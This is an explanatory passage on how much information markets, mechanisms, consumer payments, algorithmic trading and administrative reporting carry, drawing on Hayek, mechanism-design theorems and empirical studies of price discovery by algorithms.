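An assistant that votes or comments on a citizen's behalf could spare her most of the reading. Early examples include the language models that Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned to represent particular people and the "digital twins" of citizens described earlier. Such a system can consider thousands of proposals, but the citizen can approve its choices only at human speed. Jiang similarly points out that a brain implant may detect a word a person is considering, but the word becomes her statement only once she selects and confirms it.

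If a digital twin voted on 1,000 proposals a year and showed its owner a 100-word summary of each, reading them all would take her between four and 17 hours, depending on which rate above applies. She could instead check a random 50 in under an hour. That would be enough to distinguish a twin that misrepresents her 5% of the time from one that does so 20% of the time, provided she knows how she would vote on those 50 proposals.

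## How much information must a market carry?

A shopper who finds that tinned soup has gone up in price can buy something else without knowing why, whereas a citizen voting on where to build a clinic has to read about the sites first. Friedrich Hayek built a case for markets on this difference in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the facts that matter to an economy never exist in one place. One person knows of a half-empty ship, another of an idle machine or a surplus stock. Official statistics lose much of this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality.

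In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the mine or the new use. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

Friedrich Hayek was writing during a long dispute about central planning. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that planners could match a free market and even correct its failures, while Ludwig von Mises and Hayek denied it. Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, separates two claims in Hayek's position, that any alternative to the market with equally good results requires more information and that it would conflict with people's own interests. Economists later expressed the claim about information as a count of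 the numbers a system must communicate.

### Messages and mechanisms

Leonid Hurwicz began this work in 1960 with a general definition of a mechanism, summarised in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007). Participants send messages to each other or to a message centre, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every set of messages. In an election, for example, the messages are ballots. The message space is the set of messages a mechanism may use, and its dimension is how many real numbers one message contains. A mechanism is decentralised if each participant bases her responses only on her own circumstances and the messages she has received.

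Economists compare mechanisms by imagining an all-knowing announcer who proposes an outcome and some numbers to justify it. Each participant checks the proposal against her own preferences and accepts or rejects it. The mechanism works if everyone's acceptance proves that the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

In a market, the announcement consists of prices and trades. In *Comparing finite mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Marschak, 2003), a trader agrees when each price equals the most she would pay per unit for a little more of that good, measured in the good that serves as money. Suppose Ann has loaves, which serve as money, Ben has cheeses, and the announcer proposes that Ann buy three cheeses at two loaves each. Ann considers whether, after the trade, she would still pay more than two loaves per cheese for a little extra cheese. Ben considers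 whether he would sell a little more cheese for less than two loaves per cheese. If neither would, no further trade can benefit both. The message contains two numbers, a price and a quantity.

### Counting the numbers

With N traders and K goods, the announcer needs K − 1 prices, since one good serves as money. Each trader's budget fixes her trade in the last good once the others are known, so a trader's proposed trades take K − 1 numbers. Every purchase is also somebody's sale, so the last trader's trades follow from everyone else's. The total is

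$$(K-1) + (N-1)(K-1) = N(K-1)$$

For 1,000 traders and 100 goods, that is 99,000 numbers. As Maskin points out, each trader handles far fewer. A trader reports 99 trades and looks at 99 prices, however many other people are trading.

Alternatively, all traders could describe their preferences in full to a planner, who then works out the best trades. The length of those descriptions depends on how varied people's tastes can be. These figures assume that the planner already knows what each trader owns.

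| Possible tastes of 1,000 traders over 100 goods | Numbers sent to a planner | Numbers in a market message |
|---|---|---|
| Each trader spends fixed shares of her budget on the goods | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Any two goods may be substitutes or complements, in a quadratic formula | 5.1 million | 99,000 |
| Any continuous tastes in which more is better and mixtures beat extremes | no finite number is enough | 99,000 |

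Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in *The informational size of message spaces* (1974) that the market's count is the lowest possible. The simple tastes in the first row are enough to show why, by the same mixing argument as the fooling set for instant-runoff voting. If two different sets of tastes led to the same message, and therefore the same trades, everyone would also accept that message if Ann had her tastes from the second set and the others had theirs from the first. The trades would then have to be Pareto optimal for this mixture too, which requires all traders to be willing to swap goods at the same rates. If Ann's spending shares differed between the two sets, her rates would no longer match the others', so her shares must be the same in both. The same is true of every other trader, so each set of tastes needs its own message, and describing the N(K − 1) spending shares takes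 N(K − 1) numbers.

A planner needs no more numbers than a market does when preferences are this simple. Hayek's claim matters only when preferences are complicated. Hurwicz and Marschak found that the extra communication that full reports require grows without limit as the number of features in which people can differ increases.

A rule that gives Ann everything needs no messages, and its outcome is Pareto optimal because any change would take something away from her. James Jordan excluded such rules by requiring individual rationality, which means that nobody ends up worse off than they started. In *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely* (1982), he proved that the market is the only remaining mechanism that achieves the minimum message size. Any other mechanism that is Pareto optimal and individually rational requires traders to report more or to know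 more.

Jordan's theorem, as Maskin presents it, covers an economy in which people trade fixed supplies of goods and care only about their own consumption. Their preferences must be of the kind in the table's last row. The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair result, since someone who starts with almost nothing may still have almost nothing after trading.

The theorem also does not rule out planning with prices. Chander (1983), in *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation*, studied a procedure based on proposals for socialist economies. He showed that any decentralised procedure that reaches Pareto optimal results in a similar way needs a message space at least as large as that of the one he studied. This partly supports Lange and Lerner, whose planners were supposed to reproduce the workings of a market. The information argument supports prices more strongly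 than it supports private ownership.

### Why the messages have to be smooth

A count of real numbers is easy to game, because one number can encode two. Interleaving the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 gives 0.142536, from which both can be recovered. A mechanism could pack all 99,000 numbers into one this way, which would make the theorem worthless.

The trick fails when the message contains even a tiny error. The number 0.199999 unpacks into 0.199 and 0.999, while 0.200000 unpacks into 0.200 and 0.000, so changing the message by one millionth moves the second number from almost one to zero. Economists therefore require a kind of smoothness, so that similar economies can have similar messages. *On the informational size of message spaces* (Walker, 1977) showed that Mount and Reiter's result holds under some definitions of informational size, including the one Walker found most appealing, but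 fails under others.

The usual smoothness condition excludes messages about goods that people can't divide. A house goes either to Ann or to Ben, so the message has to jump when the better owner changes. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, avoided this problem by measuring the distance between two messages by how different the economies are in which people would accept them. This measure allows messages about houses, and packing several numbers into one doesn't reduce the measured size of the communication.

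Real messages are finite, so we can measure them in bits instead. Storing a number between zero and one to the nearest thousandth takes about 10 bits. The 99,000 numbers in the market message therefore take about 990,000 bits, compared with 51 million for the planner's 5.1 million numbers. Interleaving doesn't reduce these totals, because two 10-bit numbers packed into one still take 20 bits.

Counting real numbers and counting possible messages usually rank mechanisms the same way. Hurwicz and Marschak proved that if two mechanisms produce the same result, the one that needs more real numbers is less accurate when both are rounded to the same number of possible messages, provided the rounding is fine enough. For example, a 20-bit message can carry one number to an accuracy of about one part in a million, or two numbers to about one part in a thousand each.

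### Efficient choices reveal prices

Mount, Reiter and Jordan dealt with goods that people can divide as finely as they like. Nisan and Segal studied sales of a fixed list of separate items, such as licences to use radio frequencies in different regions. A phone company may value licences for two neighbouring regions much more as a pair than separately. Nisan and Segal defined an efficient allocation as the one with the highest total value to the bidders, measured in money.

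Nisan and Segal's "The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices" proves that any procedure that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if nobody mentions a price. For example, to be sure that a painting should go to Ann rather than Ben, one must know an amount between what it is worth to Ben and what it is worth to Ann. That amount is a price at which Ann would buy and Ben would not.

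With many items, each bidder may need her own price for every possible bundle. Supporting prices are prices at which each bidder likes her proposed bundle best and no other allocation would bring in more revenue. Such prices can be constructed from any messages that prove the proposed allocation is efficient. Each other bundle's price for a bidder exceeds the price of her proposed bundle by the most she could gain in value from switching, given what she has said. No bidder then wants to switch. If another allocation brought in more revenue at these prices, some values consistent with everyone's messages would make it better than the proposed allocation, so the messages would not have proved the proposed allocation efficient.

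L items form 2^L − 1 non-empty bundles. Three items form seven: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. The following example shows why the prices of all seven can matter.

| Ann gets | Worth to Ann | Ben gets | Worth to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | ABC | $100 | $100 |
| A | $10 | BC | $90 | $100 |
| B | $20 | AC | $80 | $100 |
| C | $30 | AB | $70 | $100 |
| AB | $50 | C | $50 | $100 |
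| AC | $45 | B | $55 | $100 |
| BC | $55 | A | $45 | $100 |
| ABC | $100 | Nothing | $0 | $100 |

All eight allocations tie. If AC were worth $46 to Ann instead of $45, giving her A and C would be the only efficient choice. A similar increase in her value for any other bundle would make giving her that bundle the only efficient choice, so a procedure that left out any one of her values would sometimes choose wrongly. Whatever Ann's values are, Ben could have values that produce a tie like this one. The procedure must therefore send at least as many numbers as it takes to describe one bidder's preferences in full.

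The number of bundles doubles with each extra item. If each price takes 10 bits, a person sending 10 bits per second needs one second to send each price.

| Items | Prices | Time to send them at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |

It helps only a little if bidders want few items. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems*, Nisan and Segal (2002) noted that a bidder who wants at most six of 30 items may still have to report over half a million values.

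In the worst case, settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much either. With two bidders, selling all the items together to the higher bidder guarantees at least half of the greatest possible value. With 40 items, any procedure that guarantees more than half needs at least 138 billion bits, or about 16 gigabytes. Nisan and Segal calculated that an average typist would need 164 years to enter that much data.

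These limits apply when bidders might have any preferences, and most real preferences are simpler. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, a single price for each item is enough, which means 30 prices for 30 items instead of a billion. Under the weaker condition that an extra item is worth less to a bidder the more she already has, finding the most valuable allocation can still require an enormous number of messages. But an auctioneer can guarantee half of the greatest possible value by offering each item in turn to the bidder who gains most from it.

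Identical items are easier still. Suppose two bidders each value a full set of 1,000 identical permits at $1 million, and each states how many permits she needs to reach 5% of that value, 10%, and so on up to 100%. Each bidder gives 20 answers of 10 bits each, so about 400 bits are enough to guarantee at least 90% of the greatest possible value. Finding the best allocation exactly can take 1,000 real numbers. Counting real numbers therefore makes this problem look much harder than it is in practice.

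Nisan and Segal want anyone who proposes a design for auctioning many items to state the preferences for which it works well. They don't conclude that such auctions are useless.

### Social goals other than total value

Ilya Segal extended the result beyond money in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (2007). He showed that, for a large class of social goals, any procedure that achieves the goal must reveal a set of options for each participant, and the chosen outcome must be her favourite in that set. He called these budget sets. Prices are one way to describe them, because prices determine what a person can afford.

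Matching doctors to hospitals shows how this works without prices. Suppose 100 doctors apply to 100 hospitals with one post each. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than their current partners. An announcer can prove that a matching is stable by assigning each of the 10,000 doctor–hospital pairs to either the doctor or the hospital to check. Each doctor confirms that she prefers no hospital on her list to her own, and each hospital does the same for its list of doctors. If they all confirm, at least one side of every pair is content with its current match, so the matching is stable.

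Choosing which member of each possible pair will check it takes about 10,000 bits, and naming the matching takes another 525. Full rankings from everybody would take about 105,000 bits. Checking pairs takes fewer bits because only one member of each pair has to respond, and she only has to say whether she prefers her match to the other person in the pair.

### When a few prices are not enough

A short list of prices can fail when goods are indivisible, and also when there are increasing returns. Suppose Ann grows vegetables on ten hectares, and Ben wants to build a reservoir that needs all ten. Ben would pay nothing for a single hectare, so if they consider only small trades, Ann would keep the land even if the reservoir were worth far more than the vegetables. Someone has to compare large changes as well. Xavier Calsamiglia showed in 1977 that when the value of a good can rise at an increasing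 rate as the amount grows, no finite list of real numbers is enough to guarantee an efficient result.

Later work made this less discouraging. Tian (2004), in *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms*, studied a system that combines income transfers with prices equal to the cost of producing one more unit. Its messages are finite, and its possible outcomes include every Pareto optimal one, but they may also include some that are not Pareto optimal. Nisan and Segal showed that in Calsamiglia's example, dividing the good into small fixed units gives nearly the best result with a finite number of bits, as long as people's valuations do not change too abruptly.

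Ordinary prices also fail for public goods, such as street lamps, which many people can use at once. At a single price per lamp, residents who benefit by different amounts would want different numbers of lamps. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed giving each person her own price. If a lamp costs $100, Ann might pay $50, Ben $30 and Cara $20, with shares set so that all three want the same number of lamps. Tian (2001), in *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Lindahl Allocation Process*, proved that where such prices exist, no smooth decentralised procedure with Pareto optimal results uses a smaller message space. The minimum is still larger than for private goods, since a town of 1,000 people needs 1,000 personal prices for its lamps instead of one.

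External effects, in which one person's consumption helps or harms others, can require even more information. Tian (2004), in *A Unique Informationally Efficient Allocation Mechanism In Economies With Consumption Externalities*, found that a version of Lindahl's system again has the smallest message space. If each of 1,000 residents cared separately about how much each of the others drove, the system could need about a million personal prices for driving. An ordinary market quotes one price for petrol and leaves out the effects on neighbours, so it carries less information than an efficient result requires.

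### Finding the prices, and telling the truth

All these minimums count the bits needed to verify an outcome with the help of an all-knowing announcer. Real markets have no announcer, and finding an outcome without one can take more bits. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024. Verifying who should get it takes 11 bits, one for the winner's name and 10 for a price between the two values. Sending both values in sealed bids takes 20 bits. If an auctioneer raises the price a dollar at a time and each bidder answers "in" or "out", the auction may take about 2,000.

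Markets for everyday goods work more like the rising auction. Shops raise prices when goods run short and cut them when stock piles up, and customers respond each time. Hurwicz and Marschak note that this process would typically take infinite time to reach the exact equilibrium, which is another reason to study rounded prices. The lower bounds still hold without an announcer, because a record of everything the participants said would prove the outcome, so no procedure can find an efficient allocation with fewer bits than it takes to verify one.

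The minimums also assume that people answer honestly. In the Academy's example, a buyer and a seller each name a price for a piano and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller gains by asking for a little more than the piano is worth to her, and the buyer gains by offering a little less than it is worth to him. If their true values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when the buyer values the piano at least $25 more than the seller does. They miss 44% of the trades that would benefit both, but most of these would have brought small gains, so they still get 84% of the possible benefit. No other voluntary mechanism does better on average.

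Hayek's claim about self-interest is closer to true in large markets, where one person's order barely moves the price, so she gains almost nothing by bluffing. Maskin cites a proof by Peter Hammond that, in a large enough economy without external effects, any Pareto optimal mechanism that people have no reason to cheat must produce the same trades as a market.

### How many bits do shoppers send?

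Purchases are a feedback channel from consumers to the companies that decide what to make and stock. Americans use it far more often than they vote. O'Brien and Phelps (2026) report in *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* that the average US consumer made 47 payments a month in 2025, or 564 a year, including bills, cash and transfers between people.

Any estimate has to assume a number of bits per payment. A rent payment that leaves the same account every month carries almost none. A payment that could be any of 1,000 equally likely combinations of shop and amount would carry about 10 bits. An itemised receipt can carry much more, since there are about 2²³⁶ ways to choose 20 different products from a supermarket that stocks 30,000. Shoppers buy many of the same things every week, so the real figure is well below 236 bits.

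| Assumed bits per payment | Bits per consumer per year | Compared with a three-bit vote every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 564 | 750 times as many |
| 10 | 5,640 | 7,500 times as many |
| 100 | 56,400 | 75,000 times as many |

National totals lead to a similar result. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimates that Americans made 236.6 billion noncash payments in 2024. Its *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* lists 187.7 billion of these as card payments, with an average value of $61. At 10 bits each, the card payments carried about 1.9 trillion bits, roughly 11,000 times the entropy of all the votes in that year's presidential election.

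That total overstates what consumers send, because it includes cards used by businesses and governments. It comes to about 700 card payments per adult a year, compared with roughly 370 credit and debit card payments in the diary survey. But people may forget to record some small purchases, so the true figure for consumers probably lies between the two.

Sellers need only some of these bits. A shop ordering next week's bread needs to know how many loaves it sold but not who bought them, much as election officials need only vote totals. A purchase also gives a rough measure of how strongly the buyer wanted something, which a ballot for one name can't. Someone who pays $30 for a book reveals that she expected it to be worth at least $30 to her, and she has little reason to exaggerate because she has to pay. Someone who leaves without buying reveals much less, because the till does not record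 whether she disliked the book, couldn't find it or couldn't afford it.

A market also gives more weight to the choices of people who spend more. Suppose a shop unit is vacant in a neighbourhood of 100 households. Ninety would each spend $10 a month at a laundrette, and the other ten would each spend $200 a month at a wine shop. In a vote, the laundrette would win by 90 to 10. A landlord who wants the shop with the higher sales will choose the wine shop, which would take in $2,000 a month instead of $900. Each household's choice between the two shops carries one bit, but a wine buyer's choice counts 20 times as much.

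The wine shop may even be the efficient choice in Nisan and Segal's sense, since they measure value by what people would pay. A poor household might need the laundrette far more than a rich household wants the wine and still be unable to outbid it. The voting studies described earlier avoided this problem by giving every voter the same 100 points, whereas shoppers start with very different amounts to spend. O'Brien and Phelps found that people in richer households also make more payments, so they send more bits and have more money behind each one.

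## How much of price discovery is done by algorithms?

Price discovery is the process by which new information becomes part of a market price. In currency and share markets, prices can change several times a second as traders act on news and research, and software places many of the orders that change them. Several studies estimate algorithms' share of price discovery by measuring whose orders moved the price, but somebody else may have found the information.

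### Market orders, limit orders and algorithms

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. If the best limit orders for a share are to buy at $10.00 and to sell at $10.02, the midpoint is $10.01. Ann, who wants a share at once, can send a market order and pay $10.02. Ben can post a limit order to buy at $10.01 and wait for a seller. His order raises the midpoint to $10.015 even if he never trades, so limit orders can move prices, as market orders can.

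In algorithmic trading, software chooses the price, size or timing of orders. In high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, firms trade very often on their own account and hold what they buy only briefly. Some of these firms mostly post limit orders and earn the gap between the buying and selling prices. Others mostly send market orders, often to trade against limit orders that their owners have been too slow to update.

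High-frequency trading firms, which must register in Japan, accounted for 32–37% of trading value in Tokyo-listed shares each month from January 2024 to June 2025, when there were 55 such firms (Financial Services Agency, 2025). The figure for algorithms of all kinds can be higher. On India's National Stock Exchange, algorithms accounted for about 54% of share trading by value by the end of February 2025, although people had done most of that trading until 2023–24 (Business Standard, *Trading with machine*). Firms that place their servers at the exchange to save time accounted for a record 43.4% of its share turnover early in the financial year that began in April 2026 (*NSE Market Pulse June 2026*).

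These figures depend heavily on definitions. When the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) studied 100 shares in May 2013, high-frequency trading made up between 24% and 43% of value traded, depending on the method, as the law firm CMS reported in *ESMA* (2014). Share of trading is also a poor measure of price discovery, since a firm could trade all day without bringing any new information to the market.

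### Splitting up the lasting price changes

The standard way to measure price discovery, published by the economist Joel Hasbrouck in 1991, separates lasting price changes from temporary ones. If a fund sells a large holding because it needs cash, the price may dip and then recover. If it sells because it has learned that a factory is failing, the price should stay down.

The researcher records price changes and net orders (buying minus selling) over many short intervals, and fits equations that predict each of them from the recent past. Whatever the equations fail to predict counts as a surprise. The equations then show how far a typical surprise in each kind of order moves the price once any temporary effect has faded. If c_i is that lasting movement for source i, its information share is

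$$\text{share}_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

For example, a typical surprise might move the price by 3 units if it comes from market orders, 4 if it comes from limit orders and 5 if it comes from price changes that no recorded order explains. The squares are 9, 16 and 25, so the shares are 18%, 32% and 50%.

Despite the name, an information share is a share of variance, and it doesn't measure bits. If the surprises follow a normal distribution, a source with share s reveals

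$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1}{1-s}$$

bits about each lasting price change. That gives 0.5 bits for a share of 50%, 0.21 for 25% and 1 for 75%. Two sources with shares of 50% and 25% therefore carry 0.71 bits when taken separately but a whole bit together, so the percentages add up and the bits do not. The shares also leave out how many price changes happen each second, which one would need to know to calculate a rate.

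### Ten years of euro-dollar trading

The longest record of the shift from people to algorithms comes from EBS, an electronic platform where banks and other large traders exchange currencies. *The evolution of price discovery in an electronic market* (Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes, 2020) applied Hasbrouck's method to each month of euro-dollar trading there from 2008 to 2017. EBS's records show whether each side of a trade was a person using a special keyboard, a bank's algorithm or a non-bank's algorithm. Nearly all the non-banks' activity came from high-frequency firms.

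| Source of lasting price changes | 2008 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| People's market orders | about 30% | almost 0% |
| Algorithms' market orders | about 20% | about 20% |
| Limit orders from people and algorithms | about 25% | about 50% |
| Not explained by orders | about 25% | about 25% |

The figures are rounded and come from more than one version of the model, so the columns need not add up to exactly 100%.

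People's market orders lost influence partly because their share of market order volume fell from about 65% to about 15%. Each order also came to matter less. A person's order for a million euros moved the price more than an algorithm's order of the same size in 2008, but less by 2017.

People may still have been contributing substantially to the euro's price. Limit orders had become the largest source of price discovery, and the data don't show who placed the ones that changed the best prices. People still supplied the limit-order side of about 25% of trading volume in 2017. If algorithms placed none of the limit orders that changed the best prices, they did about 20% of price discovery that year, and if they placed all of those orders, they did about 70%. The true figure lies in between, not counting the unexplained quarter of price discovery, which could have come from people or algorithms.

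Part of the change was also in how trades were labeled. Chaboud and colleagues point out that banks increasingly used algorithms to carry out large orders for institutional investors, whom traders widely regard as well informed. If a pension fund's managers decided to sell €500 million, a dealer might have typed in the orders in 2008, while a program might have split the sale into hundreds of small orders in 2017. The managers made the same decision in both years, but the data count the 2017 orders as algorithmic. Even so, the share of banks' algorithmic market orders did not rise much. Perhaps the programs used limit orders for much of this trading, which would fit the growth in that row of the table.

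Prices did adjust faster. In 2008, the price took about five trades or quote changes after a market order to come within 25% of its full lasting movement. Within about three years, this fell to around one. These events were usually 0.5 to 0.7 seconds apart, so the delay shrank from about three seconds to well under one.

### High-frequency traders in share markets

Two studies by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan cover shares. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2013, published in a journal in 2014) used records of 120 US stocks traded on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. Nasdaq had identified 26 high-frequency trading firms, leaving out big banks such as Goldman Sachs that also trade for customers. These firms accounted for about 42% of trading volume in large companies' shares and 18% in small companies'.

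The study split each price into a lasting part and a temporary error, and did not calculate an information share. It found that high-frequency firms overall bought before lasting rises and sold before lasting falls, while trading against the errors. In large stocks, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.0021%, or about a fifth of a cent on a $100 share. Their market orders predicted price changes only three or four seconds ahead, compared with eight or nine seconds for other traders' market orders.

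The firms' limit orders seemed to do the opposite. When somebody traded with one, the price tended to move against the firm afterwards. But that test left out the great majority of limit orders, which never lead to a trade. An order to buy at $10.01 may help push the price up to $10.05 without ever being filled.

*Price Discovery without Trading* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2019) uses data from Canada's market regulator that cover limit orders as well as trades. *Intraday return predictability informed limit orders and algorithmic trading* reports that a 2015 draft used 15 Canadian stocks. High-frequency traders' limit orders, including cancellations, contributed about 30% of price discovery, and other traders' limit orders contributed about 15%. A market order moves the price more than a limit order does, but market orders make up less than 5% of the messages traders send to the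 exchange.

An earlier abstract of Brogaard and colleagues' paper, which Imperial College London posted for a seminar, put high-frequency traders' share of price discovery at 60–80%. The published abstract omits that range, and the published results don't support it. In those results, high-frequency traders' limit orders contributed more than twice as much as their market orders, so the market orders contributed less than 15%, and the two together less than about 45%.

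The old range is still too high even if the price changes that no order explains are left out. Other traders' market orders contributed more than their limit orders did, so together they accounted for more than 30 of the 75 percentage points that the study could attribute to orders. High-frequency traders therefore accounted for less than 45 of the 75 points, or 60%. That is still a large share for one group of firms, but 60% is the upper limit under the published figures, whereas the seminar abstract gave it as the lower limit.

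The share of price discovery done by algorithms may depend on a market's rules. On the Shenzhen exchange in China, investors generally can't resell shares on the day they buy them, which makes it hard to profit from continuously posting offers to buy and sell. In *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that fast traders there mostly take other people's offers instead. They studied 2,760 stocks from July 2023 to October 2025. Because their data don't label fast traders, they looked for orders that exactly match the best available price. Such orders are hard for ordinary investors to place, because that price may change several times a second and the market data they see refresh only every three to six seconds.

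These exact-match orders predicted price changes from a tenth of a second to ten minutes ahead. Guo and colleagues also used the fact that heavy traffic at the market's opening delays data about some stocks more than others. When data for a group of stocks arrived faster, exact-match orders in those stocks became more common. Pricing errors fell modestly, but prices also fluctuated more over very short periods, and slower traders' limit orders became more exposed to losses.

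### Who found the information?

An information share credits whichever order moved the price, even if the trader who placed it was reacting to someone else. Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency firms' trading in US stocks followed economic announcements, market-wide price movements and imbalances between waiting buy and sell orders. Statisticians had compiled the announcements, and other investors had placed many of the waiting orders. The high-frequency firms contributed by working out within seconds what this information implied for a particular share.

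The rules for quoting prices can also change which orders are credited with price discovery. In March 2011 EBS let traders quote the euro in steps a tenth of the previous size. Chaboud and colleagues compared the ten trading days before the change with the ten after. The information share of limit orders that only changed the quantity on offer at the best price fell from 11% to 1%, while the share of orders offering a slightly better price appeared to rise. Traders presumably knew as much about the euro as before, but they could now outbid each other by smaller amounts.

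Fast traders can also profit from other people's research. In *Do high frequency traders anticipate buying and selling pressure*, Hirschey found that when high-frequency firms bought aggressively in one second, other investors tended to do the same in the seconds that followed. If those investors have information about what the asset is worth, the early buying moves the price towards its correct level sooner, but it also takes some of their profit and so reduces their incentive to do research.

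A fund might spend $30,000 on research and conclude that a $50 share is worth $50.50. If it can buy 100,000 shares at $50, it gains $50,000, which more than covers the research. But it has to buy in small pieces, and fast traders may notice the first few purchases and bid up the price. If the fund pays an average of 25 cents more per share, it gains only $25,000, less than the research cost, and may not do such research next time. Hasbrouck's method would attribute part of the price rise to the fast traders, even though they would have had nothing to detect without the fund.

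### Does algorithmic trading reduce the search for information?

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, tested this idea on US companies' quarterly earnings announcements. If investors have done their research, much of the news should already be in the share price when the company publishes its results. Weller therefore measured how much of the price change waited for the announcement:

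$$\text{jump ratio} = \frac{\text{price change around the announcement}}{\text{price change over the preceding weeks and the announcement}}$$

Both changes exclude movements normally expected of the stock. If a stock rises 10% in total and 4 points of the rise come with the announcement, the ratio is 0.4. A higher ratio means investors found out less beforehand.

Across 54,879 stock-quarters (one company in one quarter), prices before an earnings announcement contained 9–13% less information for each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading, roughly the gap between an average stock and one with clearly more algorithmic trading than most. The loss appeared up to a month before the announcement. Algorithms could therefore help prices reflect known facts faster while reducing how much new information traders uncover.

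Weller measured algorithmic trading with public data, which can't separate firms that take offers from those that supply them. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained a machine-learning model on Nasdaq records that identify high-frequency firms, then used it to estimate both kinds of activity for 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in offer-taking was associated with 18% less information in prices before earnings news, while the same increase in offer-supplying was associated with 9% more. Weller's measures mainly tracked offer-taking, which could explain why his overall result was negative.

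One would expect this pattern if offer-takers make it costlier for informed investors to trade and offer-suppliers make it cheaper. But the evidence is weaker than two separate results would be. Busy trading and research can influence each other, so both studies look only at differences in trading that go with a stock's price per share. Price matters because US quotes move in one-cent steps, which are proportionally much larger for a $5 share than for a $500 share. Ibikunle and colleagues found that higher-priced stocks had more offer-taking, less offer-supplying and higher jump ratios. Whatever the reason for the higher jump ratios, the calculation was bound to link them positively to offer-taking and negatively to offer-supplying. Multiplying the two steps of each calculation gives the same number, 0.104 (0.221 × 0.469 and 0.453 × 0.229). A further check, which used a different technique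 to estimate both kinds of trading together, also gave opposite signs and is better evidence that the difference is real.

The jump ratio rose from about 0.42 in the early 2010s to about 0.60 in 2019, so a growing part of the news in earnings reports came as a surprise. Over the same period, estimated offer-taking rose from about 27% to 31% of volume, while offer-supplying stayed near 19%. In 2020 and 2021, offer-supplying grew faster and the ratio was lower than in 2019. Ibikunle and colleagues do not attribute the whole trend to high-frequency trading, since analyst coverage, company disclosure and the growth of index funds may also have affected it. Their model was also trained on 2009 data. A version trained on Paris stocks from that year still predicted high-frequency trading there in 2017, but it explained less than 0.4% of the variation that remained after removing fixed differences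 between stocks and between days. The model is therefore much better at showing which stocks attract these firms than at tracking changes over time.

### Seconds, months and years

For anyone who uses prices to plan, a month's delay in price discovery matters far more than a gain of three seconds. In Hayek's example, a manufacturer that uses tin needs the price to rise when a mine is going to close, but whether the rise takes three seconds or half a second makes little difference. If nobody investigates the mine before the owner announces the closure, the manufacturer loses weeks in which it could have looked for a substitute.

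Over still longer periods, some prices seem to have become more informative. Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov (2016) found that, since 1960, the market values of large US companies, relative to their assets, had become better at predicting earnings three to five years ahead. Maryam Farboodi and colleagues (2022) found that the gains were concentrated in large, fast-growing companies, so investors may have shifted their research from other firms to those.

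This is consistent with Weller. A share price can reflect a company's five-year prospects better than it used to and still not reflect next month's earnings. High-frequency trading also existed for only the last part of the period since 1960, so the long-run improvement can't show what prices would have been like without it.

Language models could change who does the research. In February 2026, ESMA issued guidance for supervisors that refers to the extended use of AI in algorithmic trading. A program that reads a company's accounts and concludes that its shares are underpriced would be doing a fund analyst's job, and might then place its orders as slowly as a person. The EBS, Nasdaq and Canadian data wouldn't show how much of price discovery such programs do, because those data sort traders by speed and type of firm.

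## How much information survives administrative reporting?

In Hayek's example, a manufacturer who uses tin learns from the price alone that tin has become scarcer. A ministry that runs 1,000 job centres has no such price and depends on what the centres report. District and regional offices shorten those reports on the way up, and the people who write them may want a bigger budget or a better rating.

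### From a thousand reports to one page

Suppose each job centre writes a 300-word report every month, and each office above them reads ten reports and writes one of the same length. At one bit per character, each report contains about 1,800 bits.

| Level | Reports written | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Job centres | 1,000 | 1.8 million |
| District offices | 100 | 180,000 |
| Regional offices | 10 | 18,000 |
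| Ministry | 1 | 1,800 |

A minister who takes in 10 bits per second needs three minutes to read the final page and would need 50 hours to read all the original reports. Somebody has to discard 99.9% of the bits, so it matters which ones they keep.

Suppose people wait 20 days for an appointment at 999 centres and 200 days at one other. The national average is 20.2 days, and rounding it to 20 hides the problem. Either the average or the longest wait takes about eight bits to report, but the ministry would have seen the 200-day wait if each office had passed on the longest wait instead of the average.

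Standard categories also reduce the number of bits a report needs. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, describe a model in which the best code has precise words for frequent events and vague words for rare ones, so an unfamiliar problem is likely to end up under "other". Offices with different everyday problems would each do best with their own categories, but a ministry that wants to compare them needs a common set, which suits each office less well. Language models that summarise reports also have to leave things out, and in the test of 18 models described earlier, the summaries represented minority views less well.

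### What each level loses

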